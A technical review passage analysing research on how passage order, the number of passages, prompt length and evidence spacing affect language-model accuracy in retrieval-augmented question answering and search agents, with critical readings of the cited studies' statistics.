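The best and worst orders never differ by more than 3.2 points. Cuconasu and colleagues compared each order with random order and found only one significant difference, which is not in this table. In that case, with ten passages from BGE and no reranker, relevance order raised Qwen's accuracy from 68.9% to 71.0%. They conclude that carefully chosen orders are no better than shuffling.

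Plain rank order, however, may be slightly worse than the other orders. It has the lowest or joint-lowest score in seven of the eight rows. Reversing it raised accuracy in seven rows, and the average gain over all eight was 1.3 points. With five passages, Qwen scored 2.5 points lower in rank order than in random order. The paper does not count this difference as significant, although it does count the 2.1-point difference in the BGE case. With 1,500 questions, a 2.5-point difference would be within the normal range of chance only if at least 24% of the answers changed between right and wrong from one order to the other. The eight rows are not independent tests, because they share the same questions, but a developer whose system uses rank order has some reason to try reversing it.

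### Why the order matters so little

The researchers attribute this to two effects that cancel out. Answer passages and hard distractors both tend to be near the top of the retriever's list, so putting the top results in the positions that most influence the model's output strengthens the effect of both. This fits the controlled test, in which an answer passage helped most in the same position where a hard distractor did the most harm.

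The cancellation cannot be complete if the retriever separates relevant passages from distracting ones reasonably well. In the controlled test with a hard distractor, accuracy still ranged from 71.5% to 76.7% depending on how the passages were arranged. Cuconasu and colleagues report that most of the very top results contain the answer, and that the average distracting effect peaks a little further down. Putting the top result in the best position should therefore help more often than it hurts.

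Other causes probably contribute. Reordering the passages can't help if none of them contains the answer, and order should matter less if several do. The models also know many answers already. Llama-3.3-70B answered 72% of the questions correctly without passages and about 75% with them, so a better order could add little. This does not explain the result for Qwen, whose accuracy rose from 44% to 71% with passages.

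The relevance order may also be based on the wrong position preference. Qwen2.5-7B did best with the answer passage last when the distractors were weak, but it did best with that passage first in the test by Ma and colleagues, which used hard distractors and ten passages. An order tuned on weak distractors may not suit real search results.

In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 2023 study, tested models on a different task, answering questions about a photograph using retrieved Wikipedia passages. In the controlled part, they put the answer passage first, in the middle or last among ten passages. The distractors were wrong passages from the retriever's top 50. For three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two sets of about 500 questions, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the answer passage first than last. Removing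 the photograph did not shrink the gap in the three cases they checked, so the effect comes from how the models read text.

Despite this large gap, moving the answer passage within real search results changed the score much less. The real top ten contained an answer passage for 254 of the 496 questions. On those 254, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.6% with the passage where the retriever ranked it, 50.8% when the researchers moved it to first place and 42.1% when they moved it to last. The gain from first place is only eight questions and could be chance. Even if real, it is 1.6 points over the full set.

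This suggests that reordering helps so little simply because the retriever often already puts the answer passage near the top. A model that favors the start of the list then has little to gain from a perfect reranker. This explanation does not apply to the text-only Qwen model in the study by Cuconasu and colleagues, which seemed to do worse when passages were in rank order.

*Lost at the End* supports one part of the cancellation account, that a good position makes a distractor more harmful. The researchers put the answer passage last, after nine distractors, and looked at wrong answers that appeared in one of the distractors. When they reversed the distractors, so that the lowest-ranked one came first, the model took 73 of 190 such answers from it and only 7 from the highest-ranked distractor, which was now ninth. A distractor's position mattered more than how closely it matched the question.

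The same study tested prompts with two answer passages, a common situation with a real retriever. The table shows accuracy for 240 questions.

| Positions of answer passages among ten | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50.8 |
| 5th | 37.5 |
| 10th | 34.6 |
| 1st and 5th | 51.3 |
| 1st and 10th | 53.8 |
| 5th and 10th | 41.7 |

The model scored higher with one answer passage in first place than with two further down. When one was already in first place, adding a second raised the score by at most 3 points, which could be chance. The two passages nearly always came from the same Wikipedia article, so the second usually added little new information. But the low score with answer passages in fifth and tenth place shows that repeating the answer does not make up for poor positions in this model.

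Liu, Gu and colleagues conclude that recall is the wrong measure for such systems because it scores an answer passage the same in first place as in tenth. This is a fair criticism of recall over the whole list, but not a reason to stop improving retrieval. For almost half of their questions, the top ten passages actually retrieved included no answer passage, and changing how the reader uses position cannot fix that.

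These results come from fairly short prompts and models without a thinking mode. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, is from 2024. The questions ask for single facts from Wikipedia, and Cuconasu and colleagues used at most ten passages. Even within this range, not all findings agree. *ReFilter* (2026), which proposes a method for filtering retrieved text, reports that standard RAG lost more accuracy than its own method when the retrieved passages were shuffled.

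The order can matter more when there are more passages. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, placed the top results alternately at the start and end of the list, so that six passages appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. They tested this with Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo-12B on NaturalQuestions and PopQA. Reordering made almost no difference with few passages, which agrees with the later results for five and ten, but it consistently raised accuracy with many.

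### Choosing the number of passages

Jin and colleagues also varied the number of passages. They compared BM25 with a stronger retriever, e5, which found an answer passage in its top 40 for 90% of NaturalQuestions queries, compared with 73% for BM25. As the number of passages grew, the accuracy of all four models with e5 rose at first, then leveled off or fell sharply. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

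A simple formula shows how accuracy can fall while recall rises. Let $R(k)$ be the recall with k passages, $a(k)$ the accuracy when at least one passage contains the answer, and $b(k)$ the accuracy when none does. Overall accuracy is then

$$A(k)=R(k)\,a(k)+\bigl(1-R(k)\bigr)\,b(k)$$

Accuracy is usually low when no retrieved passage contains the answer. In a test by Amiraz and colleagues with five passages, many of them chosen to be misleading, Llama-3.1-8B answered 57% of NaturalQuestions items correctly when a passage contained the answer and 13% when none did.

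Suppose recall is 78.4% with 20 passages and 85.4% with 100, as for Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever. Suppose also that the 80 extra passages lower $a$, the accuracy when an answer passage is retrieved, from 75% to 70%, while $b$, the accuracy when none is retrieved, stays at 13%. Overall accuracy is then 61.6% with 20 passages and 61.7% with 100, so the drop in $a$ cancels almost all the benefit of higher recall. A slightly larger drop would make the longer list worse.

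The formula also suggests two reasons accuracy peaks earlier with a strong retriever. The retriever's recall reaches its limit sooner, so later passages add fewer new answers, and its distractors are harder, so $a$ falls faster.

To isolate the second reason, Jin and colleagues gave three models one passage containing the answer and a growing number of distractors from different sources, in random order. Distractors from the e5 retriever did the most harm, followed by those from weaker retrievers and then random passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with hard distractors. For a question about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, e5's top five wrong passages were all about Nigeria or its climate, and one described when the wind reaches different parts of the country. BM25's wrong passages included some about an ocean current and the climate of the United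 Kingdom.

Length may also contribute to the decline. Gemma-2-9B's context window holds only about 40 passages, so the longest prompts nearly filled it. But the decline was smaller for prompts of the same size when the distractors came from BM25, so length cannot fully explain it.

The results of Cuconasu and colleagues follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Going from five passages to ten raised Qwen's average accuracy by 4.2 points with BM25 but by only 0.2 points with BGE and the reranker. *APEX-Searcher* (2026) describes a system that searches in several steps. In its tests, the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-3B improved as the number of documents rose from one to three, then leveled off or fell on the four question sets tested.

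Retrieving so few passages does not suit every question. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested stronger models on questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. They varied the number of retrieved passages from 4 to 200 on 50 questions. With ten passages, the retriever found at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%.

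The table compares accuracy with those ten passages to accuracy with all the necessary articles and 20 others, about 241,000 characters of text.

| Model | Ten retrieved passages | All necessary articles and 20 others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 78 |

The comparison favors the longer prompts, because the researchers made sure these prompts contained the evidence, whereas the retriever had to search all 609 articles. With only 50 questions, each score also has a standard error of 5 to 7 points. But the differences are large enough to show that these models could answer most of the questions from a long prompt if it contained the evidence. All three models did worse with 200 retrieved passages than with the full articles, although the prompts were about the same length.

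For these questions, a short list of passages hurts accuracy more by missing evidence than it helps by leaving out distractors. With Ghaffari and colleagues' filter, GPT-4.1 also did better on HotpotQA with 192 passages than with 16. The best k depends on the retriever, the model and how many facts an answer requires, so developers have to choose it by measuring accuracy on their own system's questions.

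## Does length alone do harm?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of a prompt's length from that of misleading text. They lengthened prompts with unrelated essays, then with blank spaces, and then with tokens that the model could not attend to.

### Evidence the model can copy but not use

Du and colleagues split short problems into evidence and a question, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. They used four kinds of problem:

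- Variable sums, in which the evidence gives the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three
- GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, with worked steps included in the evidence
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with the filler between the problem and the answer options
- HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions

In a separate run, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B copied 97.0% of the MMLU items exactly, with or without 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, but its accuracy on the same items fell from 63.2% to 39.0% when the essays were added. Mistral-7B copied 99% of the variable lists despite the essays, but its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%. The result was less clear for Mistral on MMLU, where its copying got worse by more than its accuracy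 did.

Copying text on request is also easier than using it to answer a question. A model copies one token at a time, and each copied token helps it find the next. On MMLU, the model had to give only the number of the correct option, so it had to find the evidence and decide in one step. The copying test shows that the model could retrieve the evidence, but not that it used the evidence when answering.

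### Spaces and masked tokens

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly computed x2 as 100, but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not find x3.

They then masked the filler, setting its attention weight to zero. The model could use only the words of the short prompt, but the hidden tokens still counted toward the position numbers. In a final variant, they put unmasked spaces before the evidence, so the evidence stayed next to the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 extra tokens.

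| Model and task | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked tokens between | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, variable sums | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral-7B, variable sums | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
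| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

All 32 changes are losses, but their exact sizes are uncertain because the researchers ran each experiment only once. On the variable sums, Llama lost 35 points with 7,500 masked tokens, 24 with 15,000, 70 with 26,250 and 50 with 30,000. Scores on this task are all whole percentages, which suggests it had only about 100 problems.

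Neither of the last two variants isolates length completely. Masking removes the content of the filler but leaves the evidence 30,000 positions away from the question. Putting spaces in front keeps the evidence close to the question, but the model can attend to the spaces. Both models use rotary encoding, in which attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. If the masked tokens came before everything else in the prompt, the distances between the other tokens would be the same as in the short prompt, and the output would be the same apart from rounding. In these models, extra tokens can therefore do harm only by increasing distances or by drawing attention themselves.

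### Hidden filler against visible filler

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026; not the Liu who led the 2023 study) tested whether the stretched positions caused the harm. Its main task hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and asked for the code. The filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The model could see the filler in some tests but not in others.

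Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of visible filler, but only 48% to 54% of the time when the same filler was masked. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training. The masked run is therefore weak evidence about ordinary long prompts.

Liu also reproduced the MMLU loss from masking on two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. A shorter test on Qwen2.5-1.5B compared different kinds of filler at 4,096 tokens:

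| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Visible neutral filler | 57.5 |
| Masked filler | 53.9 |
| Visible spaces | 36.0 |

This model scored 23 points lower with spaces as filler, although Du and colleagues had chosen spaces as the least distracting option. Models may handle thousands of spaces in a row badly because prompts rarely contain them. But Liu did not test visible neutral filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so length could still explain part of the loss at 30,000 tokens.

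Liu argues that competing statements do most of the harm in retrieval. When statements in the same format as the evidence replaced the neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But most of the loss came from statements that gave the river a different code, and nothing in the question indicated which code was right. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, all five models were 97% to 100% accurate. The experiment shows that contradictions are harmful, but it provides little evidence about distractors that a careful reader could rule out.

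The same experiment links attention to correct answers, a connection that *The First Drop of Ink* did not test. Across 126,473 trials, selected heads' attention to the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the correct code's probability fell, depending on the model. Length explained 2% to 8%. Among prompts without contradictions, where the probability fell little, attention explained only 2% to 10%.

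For comparison, Zhang and colleagues put about 64,000 tokens of ordinary prose, taken from Wikipedia and news, before a complete GSM8K problem. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90%, compared with 92% without the filler. Four other models were also scored without filler. Three of them lost at most 2 points when it was added, and GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 10. Each score is based on 50 problems, so 10 points is five problems. When the problem was in the middle of the prose, Qwen2.5-7B fell to 58%, while three of the other four models stayed within 2 points of their score with the problem at the end. Neutral text can therefore hurt a small model badly, but in this test it did so only when some of it came after the problem.

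### Commercial models with 30,000 spaces

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with spaces between the evidence and the question. The table shows how accuracy changed with 30,000 spaces.

| Model | Variable sums | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude | −4.8 | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

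No loss exceeds 7 points except Claude's on MMLU, and Gemini improved on GSM8K. The researchers did not run the copying test on these models because the models sometimes refused to copy evidence from long prompts. The losses could therefore come from failures to find the evidence.

The Claude rows are unreliable. The model is Claude 3.5 in the table but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text, and the rows for variable sums and HumanEval are identical at every length. The figures fit HumanEval, which has 164 problems, since the starting score of 90.2% is 148 out of 164. The real scores for variable sums are probably missing.

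Claude's MMLU score fell 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model must often have given no valid answer, perhaps because it declined to answer or did not follow the required format. Such responses still fail the user, but the drop is not good evidence that the model reasoned worse.

### Less checking on hard problems

Thinking models can lose accuracy on hard problems even when the extra text is ordinary prose and the complete problem comes last. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data, before each problem from IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and each science question from GPQA.

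| Model | Olympiad, alone | Olympiad, after the plays | GPQA, alone | GPQA, after the plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 81.6 | 78.0 |

All five models did worse on the olympiad problems when the plays came first, though Gemini's 2.5-point loss could be due to chance. They also reasoned less. gpt-oss-120b generated about 11,900 reasoning tokens after the plays, compared with 24,200 when it was given the problem alone.

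Most of the missing reasoning was checking done after reaching a first answer. In a similar test on easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 698 tokens with the extra text and 797 without it. After that, it wrote another 1,677 tokens of reasoning with the text and 2,624 without. The researchers also removed the last 64 tokens of reasoning and had the model continue from there. It ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of extra text, and in 21% without any.

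This may explain why GSM8K scores barely changed in the test by Zhang and colleagues. A model that solves an easy problem on its first attempt loses little by skipping the check. Rodionov and colleagues gave two models 50 attempts at each of 30 olympiad problems and found that the losses were concentrated in the medium and hard problems.

The topic of the unrelated text hardly mattered. When mathematical proofs replaced Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% instead of 64.0%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% instead of 67.8%. The reasoning got shorter partly because the text was long and partly because the prompt contained unrelated text at all. A few hundred extra tokens were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on easier problems, and longer texts shortened it by about half.

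### Cutting prompts blindly or carefully

If extra text does harm, removing it should help. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, shortened the same prompts in two ways. Blind cutting removed the middle, so that a prompt cut to a quarter of its length kept only its first and last eighths. Careful cutting removed only text that the answer did not depend on. The main tests were:

- **BABILong** hides simple facts about people, places and objects in the prose of old books and asks, for example, where somebody is. Careful cutting kept every fact, including those irrelevant to the question, and removed only prose. There were 240 questions.
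- **GraphWalks** lists the links of a large network and asks for the points that a search from a given starting point reaches at a certain depth. Careful cutting kept every link that the search could use. There were 50 questions.
- **MRCR** presents a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and asks the model to reproduce one particular reply. Careful cutting kept all the identical requests and their replies. There were 50 questions.

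The table shows the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, after cutting the context to a quarter of its original length. Arjmandi did not run GPT-5.5 on MRCR.

| Model | BABILong, blind | BABILong, careful | GraphWalks, blind | GraphWalks, careful | MRCR, blind | MRCR, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.14 | +0.08 | −0.35 | +0.08 | −0.09 | +0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.18 | +0.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.66 | −0.11 |
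| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.43 | +0.01 | −0.41 | −0.04 | −0.57 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.61 | +0.02 | −0.40 | +0.04 | – | – |

Blind cutting did so much harm because it usually removed the evidence. When prompts were cut to a quarter of their length, all the facts survived in only 0.8% of the BABILong prompts. The full answer could still be worked out in 26% of the GraphWalks prompts, and the relevant reply survived in 26% of the MRCR prompts.

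If a share $s$ of prompts keeps the evidence, and the model averages a score of $a$ on those and $g$ on the rest, its overall score is

$$s\,a+(1-s)\,g$$

For GPT-5.5 on GraphWalks, the evidence survived blind cutting in 26% of prompts ($s = 0.26$), and the model scored 0.70 after careful cutting. If it did as well on the prompts that kept the evidence after blind cutting, they contributed 0.18 to its overall score of 0.27. The other 74% would then have averaged about 0.12, probably from partly correct lists. The drop from 0.67 to 0.27 doesn't by itself show that shorter prompts are worse, because most of the questions had lost part of their answer. Researchers who test prompt length therefore have to report what they removed and how often the evidence survived.

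Only three of the changes from careful cutting are statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 gained on BABILong, and Sonnet lost on MRCR. Haiku's 0.20 gain on MRCR is larger but still uncertain, since it is based on 50 questions. Arjmandi suggests that Sonnet lost because the cutting removed turns that contained useful conversational context.

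The BABILong gains amount to 20 more correct answers for Haiku and 25 for Sonnet. A quarter of the 240 questions had no prose to remove, so the gains on the others were about a third larger than the averages. Since the cutting left all the competing facts in place, the gains must come from removing neutral prose. But the scoring accepted only an exact match in the first line of the response, and with full prompts Haiku scored just 0.20 and Sonnet 0.33, so some of the improvement could be due to better-formatted answers.

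Arjmandi describes Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as already at their ceiling on BABILong. This is plausible for GPT-5.5, which scored 0.93 with full prompts, but Opus scored 0.73. On one type of question, Opus answered 90% correctly without the added prose but about 40% in prompts of 32,000 tokens. When the prompts were carefully cut to a quarter of that length, it scored 35%. Each of these scores is based on only 20 questions, but the drop from 90% is large. The remaining 8,000 tokens may still have been enough to lower the score, so the lack of improvement after cutting does not prove that the prose was harmless.

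### Full chat histories and short excerpts

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) compared much more extreme lengths. It tested models on 306 questions from LongMemEval, a test on long chat histories, giving them either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did much better with the short version. Thinking before answering raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap. Chroma sells a search database, so it has a commercial interest in showing that short prompts work better.

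The comparison does not isolate length, because the full histories also contained distractors and the models had to find the relevant parts. Much of the gap for the Claude models came from questions they declined to answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not include the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did.

Another of Chroma's tests requires no search, because the model only has to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere among the repetitions. All the models copied less accurately as the text grew. The score adjusts for the length of the text, so a constant error rate per word would not have lowered it. But the response grows with the prompt, and the models sometimes kept repeating the word until they reached the output limit, so the decline could come from writing a long response rather than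 reading a long prompt.

Chroma also hid a sentence among essays or research papers, with the surrounding sentences either in their original order or shuffled. The 18 models did better on average with the shuffled text. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference. So even when length stays the same and there is no competing answer, how text is arranged can affect how much harm it does.

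### What this means for small and large models

Model size explains some of the differences between these results. Du and colleagues' 7- and 8-billion-parameter models lost between 7 and 50 points when given extra tokens that contained no information, while most of the losses for commercial models were below 7 points. Likewise, Haiku and Sonnet improved when prose was removed, while the larger Opus and GPT-5.5 did not.

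The task matters at least as much. Qwen2.5-1.5B looked up a code in 32,000 tokens of neutral filler with almost no errors, because it only had to find one statement and copy a number. In Gao and colleagues' tests, repeated filler barely lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on NaturalQuestions, but 30,000 spaces lowered its accuracy on MMLU by 20 points. The kind of filler probably accounts for part of that difference. On olympiad problems, a much harder task than looking up a code, gpt-oss-120b lost 10 points after reading plays that it could easily recognize as irrelevant.

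The BABILong scores also give a rough idea of how reliable a filter has to be before shortening the prompt pays off. Suppose a filter shortens every prompt to a quarter but loses the evidence for a share $q$ of the questions, and the model gets all of those wrong. If the model scores $A_{\text{full}}$ on full prompts and $A_{\text{short}}$ on carefully shortened ones, the filter helps only if

$$q<1-\frac{A_{\text{full}}}{A_{\text{short}}}$$

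| Model | Full prompt | Carefully cut to a quarter | Largest share of lost evidence at which cutting still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.279 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 | 0.429 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.725 | 0.733 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.950 | 2% |

The gains for Opus and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance, so their true limit may be zero. Ghaffari and colleagues' 16-passage filter lost evidence for 21% of questions. On BABILong, a filter that lost evidence as often would help Haiku slightly and make little difference to Sonnet, but it would lower the scores of Opus and GPT-5.5 by about a fifth.

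## When the evidence lies in several places

Some questions can't be answered from a single passage. Suppose a user asks which town the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics was born in. One passage names Röntgen as the first laureate, and another gives his birthplace as Lennep. The model needs the name from the first passage to find the answer in the second.

When an answer depends on two passages, position means both where each passage is and how far apart they are. In a list of 20, passages in places 10 and 11 have the same average position, 10.5, as passages in places 1 and 20. The first two are next to each other but in the middle of the list, where many models do worst. Passages in places 1 and 20 are at the ends, with 18 others between them. An experiment that moves only one of the two passages changes both that passage's position in the list and its distance from the other.

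### Two to four passages among twenty

*Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) extended the 20-passage layout from 2023 to questions that need two to four passages. The questions came from three similar datasets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. There are 190 ways to place two passages among 20 positions and 4,845 ways to place four, so the researchers tested only a few arrangements. The table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on questions that need two passages.

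| Places of the two passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 76.7 | 65.8 | 56.2 |
| 5 and 6 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 43.5 |
| 10 and 11 | 71.4 | 58.0 | 41.2 |
| 15 and 16 | 72.8 | 60.2 | 43.9 |
| 19 and 20 | 73.9 | 63.1 | 52.7 |
| 1 and 5 | 73.8 | 63.6 | 53.8 |
| 5 and 10 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 40.9 |
| 10 and 15 | 70.2 | 56.4 | 38.2 |
| 15 and 20 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 45.2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that models do better when the passages are adjacent. Their averages exaggerate this, because two of the five adjacent pairs have both passages at one end of the list, and none of the separated pairs does. A fairer estimate compares places 10 and 15 with the average of the adjacent pairs at 10 and 11 and at 15 and 16. For MuSiQue, separation then costs

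$$\frac{41.2+43.9}{2}-38.2=4.4$$

points. The same calculation for places 5 and 10 gives 1.4 points, so the average is 2.9. The table compares this cost with the effect of moving an adjacent pair through the list, for GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small open model, MPT-7B.

| Model and question set | Adjacent pair, best minus worst place | Average cost of separation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, HotpotQA | 5.6 | 1.6 |
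| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2WikiMultihopQA | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, MuSiQue | 15.0 | 2.9 |
| MPT-7B, HotpotQA | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| MPT-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| MPT-7B, MuSiQue | 17.6 | 0.2 |

Chance inflates the first column slightly, but the passages' position still mattered much more than whether they were adjacent, except for MPT-7B on HotpotQA, where the two effects were similar.

Asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to reason step by step raised its HotpotQA scores by about 2 to 4 points but left the gap for adjacent pairs at 5.4 points. Baker and colleagues also tried replacing each passage with a short summary, which reduced the gap to 2.4 points but lowered every score by 12 to 17 points. A separate model wrote each summary without seeing the other passages, so it could easily drop a detail that linked one passage to another.

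### Ten entries in a long table

A benchmark called LongPiBench varies location and spacing separately. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, built it with about ten relevant pieces in each prompt. It has three tasks:

- finding all the rows for a given country in a table of people
- completing a program with the help of long documentation
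- picking the ten most useful Wikipedia passages for a question

The benchmark includes prompts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, but the published results are only for 32,000. For the location test, the researchers divided the prompt into 16 equal segments and moved all ten pieces from one segment to the next. For the spacing test, they started with adjacent pieces and moved them apart in 15 equal steps. With $n$ pieces in a prompt of $L$ tokens, the distance between neighboring pieces at level $l$ of 16 is

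$$\frac{L}{n-1}\times\frac{l-1}{15}$$

For ten pieces in 32,000 tokens, this is zero at the first level, about 240 tokens at the second and about 3,600 at the last.

The table shows the percentage of the matching rows that each model found in the table of people.

| Model | Location test, lowest | Location test, highest | Adjacent rows | 240 tokens apart | 3,600 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
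| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 100 | 84.5 | 80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 74 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88 | 99 | 100 | 77 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 72 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 59 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45 | 99.5 | 95 | 39 | 42.5 |
| WizardLM-2 8×22B | 1.5 | 90 | 74 | 28.5 | 59.5 |

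Spacing mattered more than location for seven of the nine models. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive to both, and for WizardLM location mattered more. Tian and colleagues suggest that larger models are less sensitive to location, since Qwen2.5's gap shrank sharply between 7 and 14 billion parameters. WizardLM is an exception, because it is larger than most of the others but had by far the largest gap. Moving the rows further apart eventually helped WizardLM, probably because some then came near the start or end of the prompt.

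Most of the effect that Tian and colleagues attribute to distance comes from the first step. Excluding WizardLM, the average fell from 99% for adjacent rows to 73% for rows 240 tokens apart. Increasing the distance another 15 times lowered it only to 69%. Gemini 1.5 Flash declined more gradually, to 78% at the fifth level, and then stayed between 74% and 84.5%.

A likely reason is that once a model finds the first of ten adjacent rows, it can keep copying until the country changes. If 15 or 20 other rows separate them, it has to search ten times. Whether the rows are adjacent therefore seems to matter much more than how far apart they are.

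The other tasks are weaker evidence. Scores for picking Wikipedia passages stayed between 86% and 100% in every arrangement. In the paper's example, the question is about eco-friendly habits and the distractors include the biography of an Italian saxophonist, so the relevant passages were easy to recognize. On the programming task, changing the spacing moved scores by 12 to 27 points, but in no consistent direction. GPT-4o-mini did best with a medium distance. Each level had at most 20 problems, so much of this variation could be chance.

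The small effect of location also depends on where the prompt puts the question. The main tests gave the question both before and after the data, whereas a typical retrieval prompt gives it only at the end. With the question only at the end, GPT-4o-mini found between 36% and 100% of the matching rows in the location test, compared with 96% to 100% when the question appeared twice. The average over the 15 spaced levels fell from 80% to 56%. In the 2023 experiments, repeating the question fixed the lookup of random strings but hardly changed the position effect in question answering. Finding rows by country is more like looking up strings than answering questions, so the results for these models may not carry over to passages that need interpretation.

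The two studies therefore differ on which effect is larger. Location usually mattered more for GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B, which had to combine passages of text, while separation mattered more for most of the newer models, which had to collect rows from a table after seeing the question.

### Agents that fill their own prompts

A search agent is a model that chooses what to search for, reads the results and decides what to search for next. Its queries, reasoning and results all stay in the prompt, so the evidence appears in the order the agent found it, scattered among pages that didn't help.

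Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied how such searches fail. They tested four open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and allowed up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. A language model used the last piece of reasoning and the answer in each run to classify whether the agent gave up, answered while admitting doubt, answered confidently, or never answered. Its labels matched those of human experts on 98.7% of 300 runs.

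One example asks for the 2005 governor of a state with three properties, including the lowest population density in its country. The agent assumed the country was the United States and named Frank Murkowski of Alaska, although it had noted that Alaska lacked the other two properties. The expected answer was Shilendra Kumar Singh, the governor of an Indian state. Xia and colleagues classify doubtful wrong answers like this one as inconclusive failures, along with cases where the agent gives up.

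The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires long web searches.

| Model | Correct | Inconclusive failure | Confident but wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6 | 44.8 | 10.6 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0 | 53.4 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0 | 53.4 | 11.6 | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8 | 58.2 | 8.0 | 0 |

No run reached the context window limit or the round limit, so the agents stopped when they could still have searched further. The models were able to answer some of these questions. Inconclusive failures were common even on questions that a model answered correctly in at least 40% of its attempts, making up many of the remaining attempts.

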